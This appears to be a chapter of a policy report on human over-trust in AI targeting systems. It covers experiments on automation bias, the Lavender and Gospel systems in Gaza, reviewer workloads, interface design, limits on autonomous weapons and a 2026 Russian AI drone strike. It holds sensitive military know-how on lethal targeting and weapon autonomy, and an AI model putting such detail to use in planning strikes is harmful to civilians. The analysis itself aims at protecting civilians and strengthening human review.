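Alan Wagner, one of the researchers behind the fire experiment, later helped test whether people would let a robot change their minds about killing. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants operated a simulated drone. They saw eight greyscale pictures for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it showed enemies or civilians. After they answered, a robot gave its opinion, and they chose again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

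The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could cause children to suffer and die, but did not tell them that the robot's opinions were random. The robot disagreed with the participant in half of the 12 rounds, regardless of who was right.

| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Right before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when it disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
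| Went against their first judgement on whether to fire | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Right after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After the robot disagreed with them, the online group did worse than chance. Across all rounds, the loss was about half as large as the table suggests, because people almost never changed their answers when the robot agreed.

The robot's agreement had a less visible effect. It raised people's confidence in their answers by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, though the robot's opinion was worthless. An officer reading a report from such a team would see that the person and the robot agreed and that both seemed sure, but nothing would suggest that the robot's opinion added no information.

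The robot's appearance mattered little. A life-sized humanoid robot in the room had no more influence than a projection of it. Online, people changed their identifications in about 68 per cent of disagreements with a human-like robot and 65 per cent with a plain machine that answered in a text box. People changed their answers more often if they thought the robot was intelligent or were unsure of themselves. Those who changed their answers had started with an average confidence of about 50 out of 100, compared with 66 or 67 for those who kept theirs. People were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so the imagined stakes restrained them somewhat.

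Participants would have found it difficult to tell from the frequent disagreements that the robot was faulty, although Holbrook and colleagues suggest they could have. Somebody who is right 72 per cent of the time should agree with an independent partner who is right 90 per cent of the time in about eight rounds out of 12, whereas this robot agreed in six. But a participant who thought she was guessing would have expected six agreements even from a perfect partner. Nobody told participants who had been right, and they couldn't look at the symbols again.

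The participants relied on the robot far more than was warranted, but many of them had no good way to tell. Real analysts can often replay the video or ask for another source. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not design the task to reproduce military targeting, so the 58 and 67 per cent figures are not estimates of how often a targeting team would give way.

### What people know about AI

If uncertain people defer to machines they consider intelligent, learning more about AI might help them judge when to defer. Horowitz and Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. The samples represented each country's adult population, except in Russia and China, where they covered only people in cities.

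Participants judged whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its wings. After five practice pictures with feedback, they had ten rounds, each with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

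On average, people changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. They think beginners are slightly averse to algorithms, people with some knowledge trust them too much, and the best informed rely on them about as much as they should.

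The rates alone don't support such a simple account. The count of changed answers includes people who accepted good advice as well as bad, so a high rate isn't necessarily over-trust. The best-informed people also changed their answers less often than the beginners, which on this measure would make them the more averse group. Few people had much background in AI, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly, so the high-knowledge end of the curve is based on a small part of the sample.

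Better evidence comes from people who had done badly in the practice rounds. When those with little background in AI changed an answer on the algorithm's advice, they went from wrong to right only about half the time, compared with nearly 70 per cent of the time for those with the most background. This suggests that knowledge of AI can help people tell good advice from bad, at least when they are unsure of themselves.

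Self-confidence also affected how much people relied on advice. Participants who got every practice picture wrong later changed more than 25 per cent of their answers after advice from an algorithm, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect practice score. People were also readier to accept advice from an algorithm still in training than from a human analyst still in training, a bad tendency in anyone using an experimental targeting system. Enthusiasm for AI may also be a risk. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* reports on civilian research, using pictures of real and synthetic faces, in which people with a positive view of AI seemed more likely to be misled by its advice.

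### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked for over-trust only in the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the algorithm's advice against the picture.

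Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 per cent), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent). These percentages understate the danger, because the totals appear to include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views and knowledge of AI. The cadets therefore followed bad advice about half as often as the public, but still did so about one time in 12.

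The cadets also paid more attention than the young public to what the researchers told them about testing. Cadets changed 8.5 per cent of their answers after advice from a source described as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when the source was described as still in training, while for the young public the two rates were almost the same. Relying more on a tested system is usually sensible, but the advice in this experiment was right or wrong at random, so the cadets were responding to a claim about reliability that a salesman could also make.

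Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. That conclusion looks doubtful, because the 45 per cent is again a share of all the easier rounds with an algorithm, and the advice was presumably right in about half of them. The cadets would then have rejected correct advice in 229 of about 258 rounds, or almost nine in ten, which is hard to believe. The count probably includes cadets whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it.

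If so, the experiment shows little about how often either group refused good advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the machine. Algorithm aversion may well be common among cadets, but to measure it, researchers would have to count only the rounds in which correct advice contradicted a wrong first answer.

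The comparison of wrong answers is more solid, but it can't show that military education made the difference. West Point selects its students, and only 45 per cent of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, in return for a tiny amount of course credit. Men made up 72 per cent of the cadets and 43 per cent of the public sample. The public answered in 2022, before chatbots became widely familiar, and the cadets answered three years later. Kahn and colleagues argue that the delay matters little because recognising an aircraft's shape needs no knowledge of AI. That is a reasonable defence of the task, but people's willingness to believe an algorithm may have changed between the two surveys.

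The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52 per cent, close to chance. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. The gap remained after statistical adjustment for practice scores, though five pictures are a crude measure of skill. Knowledge of AI also did not predict who would follow wrong advice once the analysis accounted for whether a person was a cadet. This makes AI lessons a less convincing explanation for the gap, although the sample may have been too small to reveal a modest effect.

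Both groups looked at still pictures in a short survey, so nobody had weeks to become complacent. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, because participants had no chance to notice anything the algorithm had missed. A cadet who is good at rejecting a false label might be no better than anyone else at spotting two people beside a wall whom the algorithm had not marked with a box.

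### Serving officers and combat

Kahn and colleagues describe their experiment as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and they want similar studies of non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers. They cite work by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, including a 2025 experiment by Lushenko in the US military, to show that some military groups trust AI in theory but hold conservative views about how to use and oversee it. The 2025 study used a conjoint design, in which people typically compare descriptions of systems with different features. This can show what an officer would approve of on paper, but she may behave differently when she has 200 recommendations to review.

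None of the four experiments tested trained operators who were under fire, exhausted or doing several jobs at once. Investigations of real disasters cover such conditions, but nobody can calculate a rate of over-trust from them because they leave out the many times a crew relied on a machine correctly or caught its mistake. Stress also doesn't always have the same effect. In the mock fire it seems to have made people follow a machine of doubtful reliability, while the crew of the Vincennes, under attack from gunboats, disregarded accurate data on their own consoles.

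### Signs of over-trust in a unit

A commander can't assume that her unit behaves like a group of students or cadets, so she has to look for over-trust in the unit's own work. The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of recommendations that operators reject. A rate near zero can be a sign of over-trust, but it may be appropriate if the software is very accurate or if other staff have already removed the bad recommendations.

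A healthy-looking override rate can also hide a serious problem. Suppose two crews each receive 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and each reject 50. The first crew rejects 45 wrong ones and 5 good ones, while the second rejects 3 wrong ones and 47 good ones. Both have an override rate of 5 per cent, but the second crew accepts 47 wrong recommendations and the first only 5. If headquarters sets a target for overrides, a crew can meet it by rejecting recommendations at random.

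Checking whether the override rate changes with conditions is more useful. In the earlier example, about 95 per cent of the detector's flags were right in a column where half the vehicles were valid targets, but only about 15 per cent were right on a road where one in 100 was. A crew that rejects one flag in 20 in both places is almost certainly over-trusting the detector on the road. Somebody still has to establish independently how often the flags are right, since this can't be worked out from the override rate.

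Review times are just as ambiguous. An experienced analyst may recognise a burnt-out tank in three seconds, and a five-minute review may include four minutes spent waiting for a video to load. Someone can also spend a long time reading the software's summary without looking at the evidence behind it. A log of which images and reports an operator opened is better, because it would show that the operator in the irrigation-pipe example never looked at the second camera. But an operator who knows that her superiors read the log may open the feed and barely glance at it.

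Review times are especially likely to mislead outsiders. Early reports about Israel's Lavender system described operators who had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues, citing later journalism, think this is probably incorrect and that Lavender's use instead reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, measuring review times would have directed attention to the operators, even though their commanders made the important decision. Any of these signs can mislead in the same way. An operator who follows an order to accept every recommendation above a certain score will look complacent in the records, even if she distrusts the software.

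A more direct test is to insert a recommendation known to be wrong, such as a school with an old military label, and see whether the reviewers catch it. Because the tester knows the right answer, this avoids the main weakness of override rates and review times. But a crew that rejects everything would pass, so the test also needs correct recommendations that look doubtful. It should also include people or vehicles deliberately left unmarked, or it will measure only errors of commission.

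Small tests can be falsely reassuring. A crew that catches three-quarters of planted errors in the long run will still catch all ten in a test about once in 18 attempts (0.75¹⁰ is about 0.056). Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones, because they are limited to mistakes the test's designer can imagine. If the crew knows about the test, it will probably check more carefully than usual. Keeping the test secret is difficult in a live system, because somebody must be ready to remove the false target before a weapon reaches it, and people in a small headquarters are likely to discuss it.

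## Giving the human reviewer a real chance to catch errors

A person who reviews a machine's recommendations protects civilians only if she can find a mistake and stop the strike. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A reviewer needs time to look at the evidence, and some of that evidence has to come from outside the system that made the recommendation. An analyst with an hour for every target might still not learn that a building had become a school if she could read only the software's own summary. The reviewer also needs the authority to refuse, and a commander who won't hold a refusal against her.

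### The hours a review takes

American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Reviewing that many recommendations in one day at 30 minutes each would take 500 person-hours, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, it would take less than six hours, so one analyst could review them all in a single shift.

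| Time per target | Person-hours for 1,000 targets | Reviewers on duty for 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | less than 1 |
| 3 minutes | 50 | about 2 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | about 21 |
| 5 hours | 5,000 | about 208 |

Longer reviews still let errors through. If 2 per cent of the 1,000 targets are wrong and longer reviews catch half of them, 10 wrong targets remain. If 20-second reviews catch only one error in ten, 18 remain. The longer reviews then take about 494 extra hours and prevent eight wrong strikes, which is roughly 62 hours, or eight working days, for each. These catch rates are invented, and a headquarters would have to measure its own, but eight working days is little time to spend to avoid bombing the wrong building.

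A second reviewer who also catches half the errors, independently of the first, would reduce the 10 remaining errors to five and take another 500 hours. If both reviewers read the same outdated file, the second may catch none of those 10.

A commander with only ten reviewers on duty can give each of the 1,000 targets about 14 minutes. Giving each target more time requires finding more reviewers, attacking fewer targets or starting earlier. Starting earlier works for buildings, which staff can review before a war begins, although at Minab they compressed even that work. It doesn't work for a launcher that appears during the fighting.

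A reviewer's authority to refuse is harder to measure. A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, reported that analysts in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, could once bypass their bosses and warn senior commanders directly. Two former senior military leaders said the unit's emphasis on technology eroded this custom, and they partly blame that for the surprise of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Before the attack, an analyst who had found the plans couldn't get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. She was trying to raise a warning, not challenge a target, but an analyst who can't reach a commander will also struggle to stop a strike.

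Commanders can make rejecting a target less risky for the reviewer by treating it like approving one, for instance by requiring a name and a reason in the log either way. They can also help by not judging reviewers on how many targets they clear, and by letting them send a target back for more information without rejecting it.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting in Gaza. According to Dawn, which reprinted the investigation, the officers said that an AI system called Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the claims, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100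 based on how many characteristics of a militant they matched. The Washington Post's sources said that sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing address or phone number could raise the score. People fleeing bombs also change addresses and phones, so the war may have made the score less reliable.

One officer said he usually spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The army didn't require officers to check why Lavender had marked someone or to look at the raw intelligence, according to the extract in Longreads (2024). According to the passage reprinted by Green Social Thought, the army knew that Lavender made errors in about 10 per cent of cases and sometimes marked people with little or no connection to a militant group.

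If 10 per cent of the 37,000 names were wrong, the list included 3,700 people who shouldn't have been on it. Nobody has published how many of them the army attacked. One person spending 20 seconds on each name could have gone through the whole list in about 206 hours.

How long the check took may have mattered less than what it checked. Confirming that a target is male reveals an error only when the person is a woman. In Common Dreams, an officer identified as B. attributes most of Lavender's mistakes to phones that Hamas members had given to someone else. A man using his brother's old phone would pass the check however long it took. To catch that mistake, the reviewer would have to find out who was holding the phone.

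The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies much of this. In its response to the Guardian, the IDF calls Lavender "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and says it uses no AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist. A longer statement by the IDF (2024), updated in October 2026, says that nobody becomes a target merely by appearing in the database. According to the statement, an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike.

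Three people familiar with the systems told the Post that Lavender estimates how likely someone is to be a militant, which conflicts with the claim that it makes no predictions. UPI (2024) also questions the distinction between a database and a target list. Israel claims the right to attack any member of Hamas, so a database of suspected members would in effect be a list of potential targets. The description of the rules may well be accurate, but the officers were complaining about how little checking people did in practice.

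Later reporting contradicts the 20-second figure. The Post found that vetting a recommendation took three minutes to five hours, and Kahn and colleagues also doubt that operators had only seconds. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) cites two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who describe Lavender's output as a preliminary step. Legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then examine the recommendations in a "target room", and Mimran says lawyers and commanders sometimes reject them.

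But the Post's sources support other parts of the original story. At the start of the war, the army reduced the human-derived intelligence required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. One soldier said poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male. The New York Times interviewed more than 100 people and found that the army struck targets on less intelligence than in previous conflicts, according to The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7*.

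These accounts could all be true, but of different units, weeks or stages of approval. Fortune could not verify the anonymous testimony, and Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024) found it impossible to document how far the army combined these tools with other intelligence. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the systems. The evidence suggests that checks became cursory at times, but it doesn't show how often.

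It is also unclear how much of this was over-trust. One officer told reporters that with a junior militant "you're willing to take the margin of error". Someone who says that knows the machine makes mistakes and accepts them, so a clearer display of its uncertainty wouldn't change his mind. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the army's target centre around the clock early in the war. If all of them had worked on Lavender's list, they could have spent half an hour on each of the 37,000 names in about eight shifts. They had other targets too, and half an hour may not be enough to establish what a man does in an armed group. Still, the calculation suggests that checks were very short more because of the pace commanders wanted than because the army lacked people.

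### Getting an independent judgement

Eli Talbert proposes hiding the software's confidence score until the analyst has recorded her own judgement (Wondrasek, 2026, *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*). He would also ask for a one-sentence reason and keep the analyst who finds a target separate from the commander who approves the attack. Even with the score hidden, a box around a truck or a place near the top of a list would reveal what the software concluded, so the analyst would need to see the plain image first.

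Research on civilian decisions gives this idea some support. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people think before taking an AI's advice, including one in which they decided first. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, although people liked the most effective designs least. But in the simulated drone experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, participants recorded a judgement before hearing the robot's and still deferred to it in most disagreements.

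The answer an analyst gives before seeing the software's result should affect what happens next. If she sees no launcher and then changes her mind after the software reports one, another person could examine the image without knowing which answer was hers and which was the software's. This takes extra time only when the two answers differ.

A second source of intelligence can correct errors that rechecking the first would not reveal. Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and a human source mistakenly supports a wrong target one time in five. Requiring one source leaves four wrong targets on average, while requiring two independent sources leaves 0.8. With these invented figures, going from two sources to one, as the Post describes, would let through five times as many errors. The benefit disappears if both sources heard the same rumour or are reporting the location of the same phone.

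### What the screen should show

Reviewers also need to know how likely a recommendation is to be wrong. A percentage can mislead them because uncalibrated scores look like probabilities, and Global Security Review warns that an appearance of probabilistic certainty can encourage agreement rather than scrutiny. A count from recent checks in the same area, such as "30 of the last 200 similar flags on this road were right", would be more informative. The West Point cadets' response to claims about testing suggests that soldiers would use such a figure, so it has to be accurate.

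Showing the age of the data takes little effort, and for a fixed target it may be the most useful warning. The screen should show both the date of the latest image and when somebody last confirmed what the building is used for, because a new photograph can make an old label look current. But the software shouldn't mark every old entry the same way. If thousands of unchanged missile silos carried a warning, staff would learn to ignore the one on an office block.

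Reviewers also need to know whether a judgement came from a machine or a person. In Unit 8200, an analyst could open the information behind a prediction, but reports to senior commanders didn't show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. One former official doubted that even the people preparing the reports always knew. A commander who doesn't know the source can't take extra care with machine output, and may mistake an algorithm's guess for confirmation from a human source.

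Explanations are less reliable help because they can make the reviewer defer more to the software. Software usually explains the label it has chosen, so the reviewer reads reasons for that label and none against it. "Long tube on the truck bed, driving towards the base" describes a truck with an irrigation pipe as well as it describes a launcher. Reading the explanation also feels like checking, and takes time the reviewer could have used to watch the second camera's video. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that in civilian tasks, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. An explanation would be more useful if it included the next most likely label, what would distinguish the two, and a link to the original images.

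### Practice, planted errors and civilian-harm staff

Training can't rely on general warnings about AI, and the West Point experiment couldn't show that education made the cadets more careful. Practice with the specific failures of the system in use seems more promising. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had never practised handling false alarms. But seeing failures isn't always enough, since volunteers in the mock fire followed a robot they had just watched get lost. Trainees probably also need to practise alternatives to relying on the system, such as calling another unit or opening the raw video, until they can use them under pressure.

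Planted errors can keep that skill in use. If a reviewer handles 40 recommendations a day and one in 200 is wrong, adding two planted errors a day raises the share to about one in 19 and gives her only two extra reviews. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The finding that people make more automation bias errors when software is consistently accurate gives some reason to expect planted errors to help in targeting, but it isn't a direct test. The reviewer must also learn promptly which errors she missed, and planted errors work best in a copy of the queue that has no connection to a weapon.

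Civilian-harm specialists are useful because they look for the people around a site, while an intelligence analyst looks for evidence that the site is military. The case for them rests mostly on this logic and on failures such as Minab, rather than on trials. The number of specialists also matters. Ten of them giving 1,000 targets half an hour each would need about six eight-hour shifts, whereas the one left at Centcom after the cuts would need more than 60.

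### When a second machine does the checking

Software can compare a target's file with other records far faster than people can. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that experts who spoke to Bloomberg suggested automatically comparing files with public sites such as Google Maps and sending any contradictions to a person. The value of such a check depends on its data sources. A program that searched only the main American target database could not have found the 2019 note about Minab, which was in a separate system.

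The check can also make the people behind it less careful. Let *a* be the share of wrong targets that it catches, *c* the share that reviewers would catch without it, and *c*′ the share they catch among the errors that have already passed it. If staff remove every error it finds, the check reduces the number of mistakes only when

(1 − *a*)(1 − *c*′) < 1 − *c*

An automated check can let more errors through if it makes reviewers less careful. If reviewers are shown 20 wrong targets and catch half, 10 remain. An automated check that catches 40 per cent first leaves 12 for them to find. If they still catch half, six remain. But if they assume that the software has already dealt with the problem and catch only one in ten, about 11 remain, more than without the check.

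False alarms can produce the opposite reaction. If the same program also flags 5 per cent of the 980 correct targets, staff receive 57 flags, of which only eight are right. After a few days, they may dismiss every flag.

When a target passes, the software should therefore list what it compared and what it couldn't compare, instead of showing a green tick. This applies to the function Palantir added to Maven after the Minab strike. It has reportedly caught some anomalies, but its users also need to know how many it misses.

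### What the 2026 American doctrine asks of staff

The US military revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what to attack, in April 2026. It hasn't published the new version, but Bloomberg reviewed a copy and reported on it in June. According to the article on NDTV, the doctrine says the military should avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. An appendix states that automation is no replacement for human thinking or "proactive communications". Whatever automated tools they use, commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area, and for compliance with the law of war and the rules of engagement.

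The doctrine also calls for software to help with checking by comparing and corroborating data from several platforms, and it includes new material on reducing civilian harm. But Bloomberg's account mentions no minimum review time, no required number of independent sources and no procedure for an analyst who wants to refuse a recommendation. The doctrine says that AI-enhanced decisions require unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. International law sets no explicit limits on where in the targeting process armed forces may use AI, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ. The Cove, an Australian Army site, has published five draft procedures for units because formal doctrine doesn't yet provide them.

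A new chapter discusses future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In current practice, a person initiates them. Wondrasek writes as if this change had already turned commanders into monitors with a veto. Bloomberg's quotations don't show that this has happened, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

If strikes no longer need approval and instead go ahead unless somebody objects, recommendations that nobody has had time to review will be carried out rather than held. Suppose 2 per cent of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and under either rule staff can review 400 recommendations and catch half the errors in those. When each strike needs approval, four wrong targets get through and the other 600 recommendations wait. When strikes go ahead unless somebody objects, the 12 errors among those 600 also get through,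 making 16.

### Whether automation frees time for checking

Supporters of these tools reply that automation makes careful review possible. The IDF argues that software reduces errors by organising information so that people can concentrate on assessment and verification. It told the Post that the tools had, if anything, minimised collateral damage. The argument is reasonable. A former Israeli military leader said that image recognition cut a week of searching satellite pictures to 30 minutes. In a 40-hour week, the time saved would be enough for 79 half-hour reviews.

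The result depends on how the unit uses those hours. Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that analysts had produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that the Gospel, Israel's system for recommending targets such as buildings, produced 100 a day. A team with 2,000 hours a year for checking could spend 40 hours on each of 50 targets, but only a little over three minutes on each of 36,500. The real drop in time per target was surely smaller, because Israel expanded its staff and nobody would sustain that rate for a whole year. But one of the Post's sources said that early in the war people halved the intelligence work that followed a Lavender recommendation and then sometimes "cut all the work". RUSI likewise judges that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy, and the American doctrine openly lists a faster tempo of operations as an expected effect of AI.

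Armed forces could test the claim with their own records. They would need to compare, before and after introducing a tool, how long reviewers spent on each target, which original images and reports they opened, and how many planted errors they caught. Checking what was actually at a sample of the approved sites would show whether any extra care made a difference. The best comparison would give the tool to only some teams and keep the number of targets the same for all of them, because a team that saves an hour of searching and spends it finding another target has no more time to check than before.

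## Setting limits on weapons that choose their own targets

An analyst who doubts a recommendation can recheck the target before anyone attacks it, but nobody can do that with an autonomous weapon. Its users may not know precisely what it will hit, or when and where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). They have to decide how much to trust it before they activate it, and conditions may change afterwards.

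Suppose a commander sends a weapon to search a valley for air-defence vehicles. The valley is empty at noon, but an hour later families fleeing a battle drive into it. Her decision may have been sensible at noon. But even if the weapon recognises vehicles as well as it did in its tests, each target it identifies is now more likely to be a civilian vehicle, because there is far more civilian traffic. A person reviewing targets on a screen might notice the families' cars, but when the weapon chooses its own targets, somebody has to foresee that civilians could arrive.

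### Target profiles

A target profile describes what a weapon may attack, in terms its sensors can measure. An anti-vehicle mine has one of the simplest profiles, a weight of well over 100 kilograms on its pressure plate, so either a tank or a bus can set it off. The Israeli Harpy's profile is its library of radar signals. A weapon with image recognition may use a profile that a network learned from thousands of pictures, and nobody can read that profile as a list of conditions.

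A target profile only approximates the legal category of a valid target, so a self-propelled gun still fits the profile while its crew is climbing out to surrender. Engineers can narrow the profile, for instance by also requiring a military radio signal. The weapon then attacks fewer harmless objects, but it also misses guns whose crews keep radio silence.

### Limits that people can set beforehand

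The risk of a wrong attack depends on how many harmless objects the weapon examines and how often it mistakes one for a target. If it examines *n* harmless objects and has a chance *f* of mistaking each one for a target, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Suppose 200 civilian vehicles an hour pass through the search area, and the weapon mistakes one in 1,000 for a target. In half an hour it examines 100 vehicles, and the chance of at least one mistake is about 10 per cent. In ten hours it examines 2,000, and the chance is about 86 per cent. If fleeing families increase the traffic tenfold, the chance in half an hour rises to 63 per cent. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that the weapon does not find a real target first, but it shows why a commander should limit the area and duration of a search even if she trusts the software.

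| Limit | What it can prevent | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Attacks on anything that doesn't fit the profile | Attacks on decoys, wrecks and civilian objects that do fit it |
| Area | Attacks on towns and roads beyond the boundary | Mistakes inside the boundary, or a crossing caused by faulty navigation |
| Duration | Attacks based on information that is hours or days old | Harm from a change in the first few minutes |
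| Number of attacks | Repetition of the same mistake | The first wrong attack |
| No civilians present | Most civilian deaths from wrong matches, crashes and wide blasts | Deaths of people who arrive later or whom nobody could see |
| Ability to recall | Attacks after somebody has discovered a problem | Attacks that happen too fast, or while jamming blocks the signal |

A 1907 convention already limited how long some weapons could stay active. It prohibited unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving their user's control. Since 1996 a protocol on landmines has required that at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery destroy themselves within 30 days. After 120 days, no more than one in 1,000 may still work. Engineers can test a self-destruct timer far more easily than software that classifies targets.

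A cap on the number of attacks matters most when many weapons run the same software. Fifty copies of one classifier might all mistake an irrigation pipe for a launcher, while 50 pilots probably would not. If all 50 weapons can attack, they could destroy a column of farm trucks carrying pipe before anyone learns of the first explosion.

A main reason armed forces want autonomous weapons is that they can keep working when jamming cuts their radio links, but operators need those links to recall them. Designers can make a weapon abandon its mission when it loses contact, but then an enemy could defeat it by jamming. Even with a working link, an operator may not act in time. A drone diving at 30 metres a second covers the last 600 metres in 20 seconds, and an operator supervising a dozen other drones may be watching a different one.

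### The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city less than 20 kilometres from the front. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. In August The New York Times published an investigation of the strike, based on the findings of Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators.

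Operators programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, according to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026). Near the station, the onboard software was meant to select the final target itself from the camera's images. Its developers had apparently trained it to recognise propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone never reached any tanks because it failed to get round a neighbouring building.

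The three deaths therefore weren't the result of a false positive, so better recognition of propane tanks would not have saved anyone standing near that wall. A rule against using the weapon among civilians would have prohibited the mission, because people stop at a petrol station all day. A petrol station can become a lawful target if it fuels military vehicles, but nobody has shown that this one did.

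The evidence that the drone chose its own target varies in strength. The drone had no antenna for a pilot's signals, and none of the six or so drones in its group was transmitting, so a remote pilot is unlikely. But the Polish newspaper report *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* (Rzeczpospolita) notes that a drone without an antenna could be following a programmed route. The investigators also found a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that sells for a few hundred dollars and can run image recognition. A drone could use one just to navigate, by comparing the ground with stored pictures, and the one they found contained pictures of the terrain.

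The code is stronger evidence. The module was unencrypted, and Ukrainian experts say its code showed which kinds of objects the system had learned to recognise and attack. Reporters saw two other drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers inside were its own. Meduza notes that the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, so for that drone readers have to rely on investigators from one side of the war.

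It is therefore fairly well established that Russia is sending out drones with target-recognition software and no pilot. It is much less certain that the software had selected a tank before this drone hit the wall. If it hadn't, the deaths resulted from the drone flying itself, not from its software choosing a target. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS said that, if the findings hold, these are the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with this kind of self-targeting system.

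One Ukrainian expert told the New York Times that the system's developers had trained it in virtual reality. Simulation makes it easy to show a network thousands of propane tanks, but a real street contains things that the simulation's designers left out, and classifiers are least reliable on inputs unlike their training data. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing such drones since May in Zaporizhzhia, a large inhabited city. Ukraine has run its own tests against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, according to Digital Trends. Its former defence minister says the tests killed no civilians, though he isn't a neutral source.

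### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This duty covers Russia's drones. The United States is not a party to the treaty but has its own policy of reviewing weapons. States don't have to publish their reviews, so outsiders can seldom tell whether a review took place or how thorough it was.

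Lawyers reviewing a rifle can examine how accurately it shoots and what its bullets do to a body, and leave the choice of target to the soldier. An autonomous weapon takes over part of that choice, so they also have to ask whether a commander using it could still distinguish civilians from fighters. For Blanchard and Bruun, the central legal concern is whether users can reasonably foresee and control the weapon's effects. That depends on where they use it. A radar-hunting drone might be acceptable over open sea but not beside a port whose civilian radars resemble the signals in its target library. A useful review would therefore approve the weapon only for a particular target profile and particular conditions.

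Reviewers also need a lot of test data. To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon wrongly attacks fewer than one in 1,000 harmless vehicles, testers need about 3,000 encounters with no wrong attacks (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05). To show a rate below one in 10,000, they need about 30,000 such encounters. Even a rate of one in 1,000 leaves the 10 per cent risk per half-hour search in the earlier example. The test conditions also have to resemble those where the weapon will be used, so 3,000 encounters in a dry summer are weak evidence of how it will perform in snow.

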